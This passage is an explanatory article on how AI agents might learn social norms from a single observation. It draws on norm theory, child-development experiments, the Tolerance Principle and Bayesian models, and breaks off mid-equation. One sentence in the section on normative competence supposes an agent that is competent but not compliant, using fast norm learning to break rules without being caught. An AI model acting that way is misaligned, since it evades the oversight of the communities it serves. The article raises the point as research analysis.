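# One-Shot Learning of Social Norms and Conventions by AI Systems

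## Norms, conventions and why a newcomer must learn them quickly

People who join a group have to learn how it does things, and they often pick up a rule from one event, such as a colleague's demonstration, a remark or a frown. One-shot learning means learning from a single example something that applies to new cases, while few-shot learning takes a handful of examples. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in the social version of this ability because software agents and robots now enter workplaces and online communities whose rules nobody wrote down for them.

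*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a care worker on the first day at a care home. The worker has to find out where to walk without disturbing residents, when and how anyone may change the television channel, and how residents line up for snacks. No handbook covers these norms. A care robot starting work there faces the same task. Both are newcomers, learners who enter a group whose norms they do not know.

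Suppose the worker picks up the remote control at six o'clock and a colleague shakes her head. The headshake is a sanction, which is any response that conveys social approval or disapproval, from a frown to exclusion. It points to a social norm, a standard of behaviour that a group expects of its members and backs with sanctions. Residents form the snack queue along the window because the other residents do, though the wall would also work. This is a convention, one of several workable ways of doing something, which people follow because others do. If residents also scold anyone who queues by the wall, the convention has become a norm as well.

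Norms also have a scope, meaning the people, places and situations to which they apply. The television rule may apply in the common room but not in bedrooms, to staff but not to visiting relatives, or only while the news is on. A single headshake is consistent with all of these possibilities, which is much of why one-shot norm learning is difficult.

### Two accounts of what a norm is

In a 2012 account by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, a group has some way of sorting actions into punishable and not punishable, and ordinary members take the trouble to punish even when the action did them no harm. Self-interested people then avoid whatever reliably draws punishment. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, by Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), restates the theory. Punishment here includes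 mockery, criticism and refusal to cooperate. The sorting may come from a court or a council of elders, or simply from the way people talk. A learner who follows this account watches who disapproves of what, and whose judgment the others follow.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, build norms out of conventions. People reproduce a convention because of the weight of precedent: English speakers answer the telephone with "hello" because others do, and they would have reason to switch if the others switched. Ways of showing disapproval are conventional too. When a whole society of strangers approves and disapproves in the same conventional way, the behaviour that it encourages is a norm. (A family's rule about washing hands is too local to count as a norm on this definition, and the care home's television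 rule probably is as well. Li and colleagues apply the word to small communities, which is the sense a care worker needs.)

This account implies that a newcomer must first recognise a sanction as a sanction. Leibo and colleagues retell how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with Inuit people in the far north of Canada, misread repeated warnings against public displays of emotion. Her hosts had to apply stronger and stronger ones. A newcomer can also learn from gossip about someone else's breach, which is usually more common than a first-hand reprimand.

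*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that norms consist of second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what others believe we should do. Such beliefs can differ from visible behaviour. For example, all the staff of the care home might agree that nobody should use a phone in the common room, even though half of them do so and no one objects. A worker who watches only for sanctions will conclude that phones are fine, while one who asks two colleagues will learn that they are not.

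The reverse mistake is also possible, since people can all behave alike without expecting anything of each other. Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, treat brushing one's teeth in the morning as a shared habit of this kind. They also separate fashions and customs, where people merely tend to do what others around them do, from standards of justice or fairness that people feel they ought to meet. They admit that the categories blur. For example, driving on the wrong side of the road breaks a convention, and everyone also regards it as reckless.

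The two accounts are compatible, and Hadfield and her co-authors themselves suggest asking members of a group what it allows. But the accounts imply that a learner should look for different evidence. A reprimand is good evidence on either account, because it punishes someone and also reveals what one member expects. A silent demonstration is weaker evidence on both, since the demonstrator may only be showing a habit.

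### Rules with no visible purpose

A newcomer can work out some norms by thinking about what they are for, but many can't be worked out this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "important" if following it directly benefits someone else, as with speed limits, and "silly" if it does not, as with most dress codes. "Arbitrary norm" is a better term than "silly rule", since the people who hold such rules can take them very seriously.

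Their example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the arrows warm. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips and used nine of them; they shot most of their game with a shotgun. A robot that learned arrow-making by working out which steps help an arrow fly would leave out the smoked feathers and the warming, and it would be breaking the rules of the village. The best evidence that these are rules is the treatment of one man whose arrows are 2.3 metres long and carry bright feathers. The others mock him, and he alone does not socialise with the village. (This is a single case, and his arrows may be a symptom of his isolation as much as a cause.)

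Why would a group keep such rules? Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer an answer from a simulation. Each member of a group of 100 decides, round after round, whether to stay. Membership pays only if enough of the others are willing to punish: under an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 when the bystander is not. Members do not know the share of punishers, so they estimate the chance of meeting one as

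$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

where α counts the punishers they have observed and β the non-punishers, each added to a starting value. Interactions under silly rules bring the victim no gain or loss, but they add to both counts. A group with many silly rules therefore gives its members many cheap looks at who will enforce.

When enforcing silly rules cost little, groups with many of them survived a false alarm about too few punishers better than groups with few. They also broke up sooner when the share of punishers really had fallen too low for membership to be worthwhile. At a cost of 0.02 per interaction, however, groups with many silly rules collapsed fast. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports a related benefit for simulated agents that have to learn enforcement and compliance from reward.

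The 2018 simulation leaves out the newcomer's problem, though. Its members know every rule from the start and only have to find out how well the group enforces them. For a newcomer, each arbitrary norm is one more thing to learn, and one they cannot work out by reasoning about its purpose.

### Why a few lessons per rule are too many

Newcomers must learn norms quickly because there are so many of them. According to *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), groups classify almost every behaviour as acceptable or not, and even the freedom to choose one's own books is a norm. These classifications vary from place to place. Hawkins and colleagues write that a passenger alone in a taxi sits in the back in England and in the front in Australia, and that dinner guests arrive on time in Germany and fashionably late in Brazil.

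Much of what a newcomer must learn is never stated. People agree on who is standing too close in a conversation, but they could not put the correct distance into words that everyone would accept. Leibo and colleagues call such norms implicit. Sanctions rarely make the rule explicit either. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance and withdrawal of cooperation among the usual sanctions, and a newcomer met with silence still has to work out what caused it.

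Norms also change, some over decades and some much faster. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a minority kept to a different convention, and the whole group adopted it once the minority exceeded roughly a quarter of the members. A learner who needs years of examples may finish learning a rule after the group has dropped it.

Until newcomers learn a group's norms, their mistakes put them at risk of ridicule or exclusion. These mistakes can also harm the group. For example, Leibo and colleagues point out that one person who does not know how to move around the London Underground can disrupt everybody else.

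A norm that works well produces little evidence that it exists, which is a particular problem for a slow learner. In the simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, would-be offenders comply whenever a punisher is present, so no punishment takes place. Li and colleagues met the same difficulty when they designed their test of AI newcomers, so they placed at least one rule-breaker in every learning episode to give the newcomers something informative to observe.

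Suppose, for illustration, that the care home has 100 local rules and the worker notices one breach a day. If the breaches are spread evenly over the rules, a worker who needs one lesson per rule knows them all after 100 days. A worker who needs ten lessons per rule takes 1,000 days, which is longer than many people stay in a job. An even spread is an optimistic assumption. If breaches fell at random among the rules, then after 100 days the one-lesson learner would know about 63 of them and the ten-lesson learner would almost certainly know none. Real newcomers also ask questions and watch people comply, but compliance is weaker evidence than a sanction because it only narrows the list of possible rules, while a sanction shows directly that the group objects to something.

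Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define competence in a way that takes into account how an agent performs while it is still learning. An agent is ε-competent if its average performance across the communities it might enter is within ε of that of an agent that already knew the rules. They note that if an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it and being punished, ε cannot fall below a certain minimum. With the invented numbers and one unit of harm per punishment, that minimum is 100 units for a learner who needs one lesson per rule and 1,000 for a learner who needs ten.

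Learning each rule from a single lesson is a realistic standard. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which two- and three-year-olds inferred a norm after one observation.

### Fixing values in training, or reading norms on the spot

Most AI agents today run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next and then usually train further to follow instructions. An LLM can also adapt to examples or instructions in its input without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it is the obvious way an LLM could learn a norm from one event.

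Developers usually try to make an LLM behave acceptably during training. They ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model towards the preferred sort, or they write a list of principles and train the model to follow it. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell think these methods are worth pursuing but insufficient, because no set of instructions can be complete. They imagine an agent that selects suppliers for a large retailer and sees a message from a local official urging the retailer to drop a supplier that opposed his re-election. The retailer's instructions cover price, quality and delivery, but not a request like this. Human employees fill such gaps using the norms around them, though those norms also have gaps and conflicts.

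The three therefore propose to build AI with normative competence: the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust its own behaviour. They stress that the agent must do this when it acts, and that developers cannot build in the results beforehand. In their formal version, the agent is uncertain about which actions the community permits, how people respond to breaches, and how everyone behaves as a result. It updates its beliefs about each of these as it receives feedback.

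Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay names several capabilities that such an agent would need beyond detecting and attributing sanctions. It would have to predict how a group would classify an action before taking it, and learn what sanctioning has in common across communities so that it could adapt to each new one faster. It would also have to know whom to ask, so the essay proposes new institutions, backed by citizen assemblies or juries, that agents could consult for a ruling. Such an institution might settle the supplier's case, but it is hard to imagine one that would rule on the snack queue.

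The authors distinguish competence, the ability to predict and avoid punishment, from compliance, which means keeping to the rules even where nobody would catch a violation. An agent could be competent without being compliant, and fast learning alone would then make it better at breaking rules without being punished.

All this is a research agenda, and the essay contains no experiments. Its optimism rests partly on people's ability to learn norms. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, claims that anyone dropped into any human community, at any point in history, could work out its norms by observation. This is plausible if they have enough time, but Briggs's stay with the Inuit suggests that a capable adult may need more than one hint.

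One objection is that LLMs have already learned most norms from their training text. Leibo and colleagues make a strong case for part of this. In 2016, safety researchers worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. An LLM doesn't need that specification, because the difference appears throughout its training text, and a user can tell it to behave as a human janitor would. Much of what a care robot needs to know on its first morning can surely be learned from that text too.

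Training cannot teach a robot every norm. Its training text does not record which side of a particular common room the queue forms on, or that the staff changed the television rule last week. Hadfield points out that a community may have a totally new rule that no one has seen before. If a norm is arbitrary, a newcomer also cannot guess it from its purpose. Early tests suggest that LLM agents have difficulty with such norms. When Li and colleagues tested models on invented norms, the best model finished its task without breaking any in 55.3% of episodes.

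However, Li and colleagues made their norms arbitrary on purpose, as did Wynn and colleagues. Neither test measures what share of a real workplace's rules a model trained on a lot of text could have predicted, and the strength of the objection depends on that share. Even imperfect predictions are useful because they give the model a prior, which is the set of probabilities a learner assigns before seeing new evidence. A robot whose model was trained on descriptions of a thousand common rooms might start with three or four likely television rules, and one headshake at six o'clock could then be enough to choose between them.

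## How fast children and adults infer a norm

Three-year-olds sometimes infer a rule from seeing a single action. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) let children see an adult perform one odd action with an object. Nobody explained the action or reprimanded anyone. When a puppet later handled the same object differently, many children objected. Any claim that a machine learns norms as fast as people do needs a human comparison of this kind, so the details of what the children saw and how often they objected matter.

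### A single action

The first experiment involved 48 children from a German city, just over three years old, with 16 in each of three conditions. A woman rummaged in her bag, took out an unfamiliar object and then a tool, and laughed in surprise at each. In one task she then pushed the object forward with the flat end of the tool, as if she had just thought of it. In the first condition, the woman was running the session, and she made eye contact with the child and said "Look!" first. In the second, she was a stranger at the next table who acted deliberately but didn't look at the child. In the third, the stranger pushed the object by accident and said "Oops!"

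A hand puppet "slept" through all this. The child had a turn with the objects, and then the puppet woke up and used a different method to move the object, with much the same result. Schmidt and colleagues counted a protest whenever the child treated the adult's way as the standard. For example, the child might say that the puppet was wrong, tell it "Not like this!", show it the adult's way or report it to the experimenter. Each child did four tasks with different objects.

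In the second experiment, another 48 children saw similar actions on rubbish, such as a damaged snail shell or a crumpled piece of paper. The adult pulled these out of a bin bag so that the children would not think the objects had a proper use.

| Mean number of tasks with a protest, out of four | Adult teaches the child | Child watches a deliberate action | Child watches an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
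| Objects from the adult's bag | 1.56 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Rubbish from a bin bag | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children in the two deliberate conditions combined protested significantly more than children who saw an accident (p = 0.022 and p = 0.025). Between those two conditions, teaching made no significant difference (p = 0.47 and p = 0.76), but groups of 16 are too small to show that it has no effect. In the first experiment, children who only watched could plausibly protest anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.75 times as often as children who were taught (95% confidence interval).

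Another aspect of the adult's manner did matter in an earlier study by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011). Young three-year-olds inferred a norm when the adult treated the action as familiar, rather than as something she was making up on the spot. In the 2016 experiments the adult always made the action up, and the children still protested. The two results are consistent if an improvised action is weaker evidence of a norm than a familiar one but stronger evidence than an accident. This is only a guess, because the 2016 experiments had no familiar action to compare.

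Even at the highest average in the table, children protested in only 39% of tasks. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some were too shy, and they note similar rates in studies where an adult stated the rule. But their count of protests is generous, because a child who says "Not like this!" may only want the puppet to play the same game. The children had also practised correcting the puppet during a warm-up. The accident condition controls for this, because children who simply liked correcting the puppet would also have corrected it after accidents.

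The children were also wrong, because there was no rule about snail shells for the puppet to break. Schmidt and colleagues call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists" for this reason. Children of this age also over-imitate, copying actions that serve no purpose in the task. A care robot that inferred norms this readily might see a colleague fold one napkin into a triangle and start correcting the residents' napkins. The experiments measured how readily children infer a norm but could not measure how accurately they do so, because there was no true norm to find.

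Paulus and Schmidt report in *The early development of the normative mind* that by age three, children apply the rules of a game only in certain contexts.

### What infants expect

Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, looked for early signs of this ability in 11-month-olds, who are too young to protest in words. They showed the infants short animated stories. In one, a character knocks two balls together, a second character does the same, and the first responds happily. A third character either copies the action or does something else, such as throwing the balls in the air. The first two then either welcome the third with happy faces or make an angry sound and turn away.

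An infant who expects conformity to bring approval should be surprised when the pair rejects a character who copied them or welcomes one who didn't. Köster and Hepach measured surprise by how much the infants' pupils widened, and they widened more in these two cases (F(1, 28) = 6.17, p = 0.019). Neither an angry reaction nor a new action had a significant effect by itself, so novelty alone does not explain the result.

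The researchers had also predicted that infants would look longer at the unexpected endings, but they found no significant effect (p = 0.257). In a control, objects moved by themselves, either consistently or inconsistently, and the characters reacted happily or angrily. The infants' pupils showed no effect, but the control used only 20 infants and one trial per condition, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

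This falls slightly short of one-shot learning, because each story showed the action twice and also showed one character approving of another who had copied it. The researchers concede that the infants may only expect certain reactions, without any sense that the third character ought to conform. Even that expectation would speed up later learning. A child who already expects disapproval to follow non-conformity can use a frown to work out which action was wrong, without also having to learn what a frown means.

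### What people do and what they approve of

Psychologists distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what people consider appropriate. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025) reviews experiments on both. Many of these use the Dictator Game, in which a child receives something, such as sweets, and decides how much to give to another person.

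In one of these experiments, McAuliffe, Raihani and Dunham told American children aged four to nine either how many sweets they should give or how many most other children give. With either wording, the children gave more when the number was generous than when it was selfish. House and colleagues showed children in six societies a video in which a local adult called the generous choice right and the selfish choice wrong. These children chose the generous option more often than children who heard that both choices were fine. The effect emerged between the ages of six and eight and grew stronger with age. One statement by one adult can therefore change how generous a child is, at least immediately afterwards.

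A silent demonstration seems to have less effect. Children aged four to eight gave more after watching two or three people give generously, but researchers did not find this when one person gave generously several times. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that three-year-olds treated a stranger's improvisation as a rule. Part of the explanation may be that giving away sweets requires a sacrifice that correcting a puppet does not. The children may also have reasoned that one person's repeated generosity shows only what that person is like.

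In their own experiment on newcomers, Schroeder and colleagues gave 99 children from the Boston area, aged nine to eleven, a slideshow tour of an invented "Neighborhood X". About half of the children saw residents behaving well, for example cleaning up graffiti, and the others saw closely matched bad behaviour, such as spraying it. The children then estimated how many people there would do each of five things, only two of which the slideshow had shown: recycle, litter, help an elderly neighbour with groceries, keep a library book forever, or keep someone else's package.

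The two groups' estimates differed sharply, even when the researchers excluded the behaviours shown in the slides. Children who thought better of the neighbourhood also gave more in a Dictator Game with a child from there, although no slide had shown anyone giving. The change was limited to that neighbourhood. When the children later had a chance to help the experimenters, their views of their own neighbourhoods were the best predictor of helping.

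This is few-shot learning, because the slideshow contained several scenes that were consistent with one another. The children's estimates were also about descriptive norms. The sample was narrow, since nearly all the children had two parents of European ancestry and most lived in homes their parents owned. Still, the experiment shows that a newcomer can extend a few observations to behaviour they have not seen. This works because the behaviours share a moral direction. People who spray graffiti may well fail to return library books too, but neither behaviour would help a newcomer work out where the neighbours queue for snacks.

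Adults adjust in a similar way when they move. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania who often change camps. The average contribution of a person's current campmates to a common pool predicted how much that person gave, but the person's own previous contribution did not. The finding does not show how quickly people adjusted.

### Adults and the Tolerance Principle

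When the examples conflict, adults seem to wait for more of them. Guilbeault, Caplan and Yang argue in *A Simple Threshold Captures the Social Learning of Conventions* (2026) that people try out different behaviours until the exceptions to one pattern become rare enough, and then commit to it. The paper's abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Mathematical Rule for How Social Norms Click*.

The threshold comes from research on how children learn grammar. A child learning English hears "walked" and "played" but also "went" and "ran", and must decide whether adding "-ed" is a rule. Yang, in *A User’s Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, proposes that a learner will extend a rule to new cases if

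$$e \le \frac{N}{\ln N}$$

where N is the number of items the rule could cover, e is the number that do not follow it, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Yang derives this from the time it takes to find a word's form in memory. Without a rule, the learner keeps a list of all N words, the most frequent first, and searches it from the top. With a rule, the learner lists only the exceptions, checks those first and applies the rule to everything else. The more exceptions there are, the longer every regular word has to wait. Yang assumes that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the second most common word is half as frequent as the first. The average search then takes N/H_N steps without a rule, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. With a rule it takes

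$$\frac{e}{N}\cdot\frac{e}{H_e} + \left(1-\frac{e}{N}\right)e$$

For ten verbs, the full list takes 3.41 steps on average. A rule with four exceptions takes 3.17 steps and a rule with five takes 3.59, so the learner should accept four exceptions but not five. The simple formula gives the same answer, since 10/ln 10 is about 4.3. The allowed share of exceptions is smaller for larger sets. A set of 100, for example, can have 21. In a large collection of speech to children, Yang counts 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 are irregular. That is below the threshold of about 147 exceptions, so "-ed" qualifies as a rule.

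Guilbeault and colleagues applied the formula to the name game, an online experiment in which two randomly paired players see a stranger's face and each type a name for it. They earn money if the names match and lose some if they don't. Any name will do, so the choice is a pure convention. *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (2015) describes a simulated version, in which agents start with no words, invent some and pass them on in pairs until everyone uses the same one. Human groups take about 30 rounds to agree, whatever their size, according to the University of Pennsylvania's news site, Penn Today.

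The researchers reconstructed what each player had seen and tried to predict the player's next choice. *How People Learn Social Norms*, an unsigned summary of the study, describes a version in which players remember their last 12 plays. A player can tolerate up to 12/ln 12 exceptions, or about 4.8. In practice this means four, so the player commits to a name once it makes up eight of the 12 plays. Until then, the player picks names at random, favouring the more frequent ones.

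Penn Today reports that this model predicted nearly nine in ten choices. A model in which players copy their latest partner predicted about eight in ten, and one in which they always choose the most common name predicted roughly six in ten. The unsigned summary reports that this last model was right 75% of the time once players' memories were full, but only about 31% early in the game, so Penn Today's figure of six in ten may be an average over the whole game. The lead over copying is modest, but most models will predict the same name once a group has agreed, so a good model can gain an advantage only in the rounds before that.

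According to the abstract, the threshold model also outperforms Bayesian models, in which a learner updates the probability of each option after every observation. The abstract gives no figures for this comparison. In a further preregistered experiment, pairs of people had to infer non-linguistic patterns of behaviour while the researchers controlled the amount of noise in the signals. The threshold model again reproduced the participants' learning rates best.

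These results count against the Bayesian models the researchers tested, but not against every Bayesian model. A Bayesian learner's behaviour depends on its prior and on how it turns beliefs into choices. A learner that always picks the likeliest name behaves very differently from one that picks names in proportion to their probability. In the unsigned summary, when one name made up 48% of a player's memory, the player chose it about 61% of the time, which falls between the behaviour of those two learners. Guilbeault and colleagues call their equation parameter-free, but a modeller still has to decide how many plays a person remembers.

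The threshold also helps explain why a minority must make up about a quarter of a group to overturn its convention. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes an experiment in which Centola and colleagues planted players who kept pushing a new name. In groups where the planted players reached that share, 72% of the real players adopted the name, and very few did in groups below it.

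A rough calculation shows how a threshold could produce this. Suppose players meet at random, remember 12 plays and give up the old name when five or more of those plays contradict it. If 10% of the group are dissenters, a player remembers five or more contradictions about 0.4% of the time. If 25% are dissenters, this rises to about 16%. Players who give up the old name then contradict it in their plays with others, which can lead the group to abandon it.

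### Do the two findings conflict?

Differences between the tasks probably account for most of the large apparent gap in learning speed between a child who corrects a puppet after one demonstration and an adult who waits for eight matching plays out of 12.

Players in the name game start without a convention and create one as they play. Their early choices conflict, and anyone who commits to the wrong name loses money. The three-year-olds saw only one action until the puppet arrived. They could have taken the puppet's action as a sign that either way was fine, but they had reason to discount it because the puppet had missed the demonstration and bungled two simple tasks during the warm-up. In the name game, no player knows better than another, so every mismatch counts as evidence.

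It is also unclear what the Tolerance Principle implies about a single observation. When N is 1, the logarithm is zero and the formula is undefined. The argument about search time still applies, and it supports forming a rule immediately, because a rule with no exceptions leaves nothing to search. But Yang's stricter version, for cases the learner has not yet observed, requires positive examples of at least N − N/ln N items before the learner extends a rule to all N. Suppose that ten residents of the care home queue for snacks. The new care worker must see six of them queue by the window before she infers a convention if N counts all ten, but just one if N counts only the residents she has seen.

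Yang's work on grammar leaves open which count applies to a social convention. Yang counts different words and ignores how often each occurs, whereas the 12 plays in the name game are repeated attempts to name one face. The extension from grammar to conventions may still be right, since the model predicts the choices well, but the argument about word lists does not establish it.

Single events do affect players in the name game. After meeting a name once, they might try it themselves, but they take longer to commit to it because they need to know whether the others will use it too. Similarly, a care worker who sees one resident queue by the window can reasonably join the queue there, but she would be rash to tell off a second resident for standing by the wall. The three-year-olds were rash in this way when they saw one person do something and then objected to someone else doing it differently.

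People can infer a candidate norm from one event when nothing contradicts it, and one explicit statement can change a choice that involves personal sacrifice. They need repeated evidence to settle on one of several competing conventions or to abandon an established one. A machine that learns a settled group's rule from one clear event would therefore match people at their best, but requiring it to settle a disputed convention from one event would set a standard that adults do not meet.

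Researchers could measure the human standard more directly with the name game. They could add one new player to a group that has already agreed on a name, and count the plays until the newcomer adopts it for good.

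## What one observation tells a learner about a norm

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, tells a learner how far a single event should change their belief in a norm. The learner starts with a prior. They then ask how likely the event would be if the norm existed, and how likely it would be if it did not. The more these two probabilities differ, the more the event should change the belief. If N is the norm and E is the event, then

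$$P(N \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid N)\,P(N)}{P(E \mid N)\,P(N) + P(E \mid \text{not } N)\,P(\text{not } N)}$$

where P(N) is the prior, P(E | N) is the probability of the event if the norm exists, and P(N | E) is the learner's belief after seeing the event.

### One event in a canteen

Suppose the new care worker has lunch in the staff canteen, which has a rack for used trays at the far end and no sign. She thinks there is a 0.30 chance that staff expect each other to return their trays. She also guesses that people return trays with probability 0.95 if this norm exists and 0.40 if it does not, since some people are tidy anyway. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If she then sees a colleague return a tray, her belief becomes

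$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.30}{0.95 \times 0.30 + 0.40 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.285}{0.565} \approx 0.50$$

Suppose she starts again from 0.30 and sees a colleague walk away from his tray. Her belief falls to 0.03. Then someone at the next table tells him to take it back. She thinks a bystander would do this half the time if the norm existed and once in a hundred times if it did not, so her belief rises to 0.64.

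| What the worker sees | Probability under the norm | Probability without it | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague returns a tray | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A colleague abandons a tray | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Someone then reprimands him | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

These events are easier to compare using odds, which are the probability that the norm exists divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each event multiplies the odds by its probability if the norm exists divided by its probability if it doesn't. A return multiplies them by about 2.4 and a reprimand by 50, so one reprimand shifts the odds as much as four to five returns. If people would return their trays with probability 0.80 even without a norm, it would take about 23 returns to match one reprimand.

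However, the worker sees a reprimand only after a breach, and the breach divides her odds by 12. Together, the breach and the reprimand multiply her odds by about 4.2, less than two returns would. A reprimand raises her odds much more if she is the one who left the tray. She didn't know the rule, so her own lapse is no evidence about whether it exists, and the reprimand raises her probability from 0.30 to 0.96.

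These results depend heavily on the 0.01 probability of a reprimand over trays when there is no norm. If the canteen has some fussy regulars who raise that probability to 0.10, the worker who sees the breach and the reprimand should give the norm a probability of 0.15 instead of 0.64.

Returns by different people are also stronger evidence of a norm than repeated returns by one person. Suppose that without a norm, 40% of staff always return their trays and the rest never do. Seeing one colleague return his tray ten times is hardly better evidence than seeing him return it once, because he may just be tidy. Ten returns by ten different people would multiply the odds that a norm exists by about 5,700. This could be why repeated giving by one person had no clear effect on children. Bayes' rule also fits the finding that three-year-olds rarely protested after seeing an accident, since accidents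 are about as likely with a norm as without one.

People rarely break a norm that works well, so *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) proposes learning from compliant behaviour instead of violations. This would work in the canteen, but more slowly.

The worker can act without being certain. If a reprimand is ten times as unpleasant as the walk to the rack, she should return her tray whenever her belief is above about 0.2, and it was already above that when she walked in.

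### Which trays, and whose?

A learner who assigns a probability of 0.64 to the norm's existence still doesn't know its scope. The rule might cover trays anywhere in the building, or only trays in this canteen. It might apply only to the man who got the reprimand, perhaps because he has left a mess before. Under all three versions, he would probably return his tray, and someone might tell him off if he didn't. The event is equally likely under each version, so by Bayes' rule, observing it doesn't change their relative probabilities.

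If the worker's prior favoured the three versions in the ratio 5 : 4 : 1, then after the reprimand she assigns probability 0.32 to the building-wide rule, 0.26 to the canteen rule and 0.06 to the rule for one man, which is still a ratio of 5 : 4 : 1. A worker who came from a home where every room had its own rules might start with 1 : 8 : 1 and would still have that ratio afterwards. Both women saw the same thing and reasoned correctly, but they will behave differently when they next carry a tray into the residents' lounge.

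A second event can help distinguish the versions of the rule if they predict different reactions to it. If the first worker sees a nurse leave a tray in the lounge in front of the same bystander, who says nothing, her belief in the building-wide rule falls from 0.32 to about 0.02. Until she sees an event like this, she has only her prior to determine the scope. If a machine appears to learn a norm and its scope from one event, either its prior already favoured that scope or the event contained more information than a bare reprimand, such as an explanation.

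### Do people reason this way?

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) tested whether people update their beliefs this way. They propose that people explain behaviour by two kinds of hidden cause, the desires of individuals and the norms that constrain everyone in the same setting. Because norms are shared, a learner can combine evidence about a norm from several people.

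Each of their scenarios has an actor and a judge. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray instead of returning it. Casey, who has been watching, can either say nothing or ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy can ask Avery to pick it up. The judge may want the tray returned whether or not there is a norm, as the fussy regulars in the canteen might.

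Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States. Some rated how likely the norm and the desires were before anyone acted, and others rated how likely each action was given the norm, the desires or both. Tan and Ong used these ratings in Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the norm and the desires were after the actions. They compared the results with the ratings of a separate group of about 50 people per scenario, who judged the same likelihoods after seeing the actions.

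They tried three versions of the theory that differ in how norms affect behaviour, and two simplified versions. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and people's average judgments.

| Version of the theory | Trays | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect both desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
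| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

In both scenarios, people thought the norm less likely after a violation and more likely again after a reprimand, as in the canteen. Tan and Ong favour the version in which norms affect both desires and actions, mainly because people rated both as depending on the norm when asked directly.

The correlations are weaker support than they look. Each rests on a handful of averaged judgments, and for trays, a version of the model without norms correlated as well as the one the researchers prefer. The norms were also familiar. Tan and Ong report that many participants were certain the norm existed before they saw anyone act, which made it hard to detect any increase in their belief after someone complied. They suggest repeating the experiment in a more alien setting where people have no idea what the norms might be, which is the position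 of a newcomer facing an arbitrary norm.

The results are also averages, and participants differed a lot. If each person switched abruptly from doubting a norm to accepting it, but at different points, the average would still change gradually. The experiment is therefore compatible with the threshold that Guilbeault and colleagues found in the name game. It supports the view that people in general move in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but it can't show that any one person calculates as the rule prescribes.

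### An agent that infers rules by watching

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built the same idea into simulated agents. The agents live in a small two-dimensional world and earn reward by eating apples. Apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby and when the river is dirty, so the group does better if at least one agent cleans the river and all of them leave some apples in each orchard. Each agent has a territory and an appearance that shows its role as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

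The setting is a Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act at each step, the world changes in response, and each agent receives a reward. Oldenburg and Tan add norms to make what they call a norm-augmented Markov game. A norm ν is a function that takes the history of an agent's behaviour and returns 1 if the agent has violated the norm and 0 if it has not. Each agent has a prior over which norms everyone follows, allowing for a small rate of violations. It also has a cost C for breaking each norm, so that what it tries to maximise is

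$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{N} P_i(N \mid h) \sum_{\nu \in N} C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h)$$

where R is its ordinary reward, h is the history so far and N ranges over possible sets of norms. The agent thus avoids breaking a norm in proportion to how strongly it believes in it. The designers build in this motive to comply, so the agents only have to learn what the norms are.

A candidate rule can be a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition forbids an action with a certain effect, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The researchers generated 68 candidates by combining conditions and numerical limits, and gave each a prior probability of 0.05.

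To update its beliefs, the learner watches what the others do and asks how likely that action would be if a given rule were in force. It answers by planning as if it were the other agent. For each possible action a in state s, it estimates Q, the total future reward the other agent could expect if it obeyed the rule ν. The update is then

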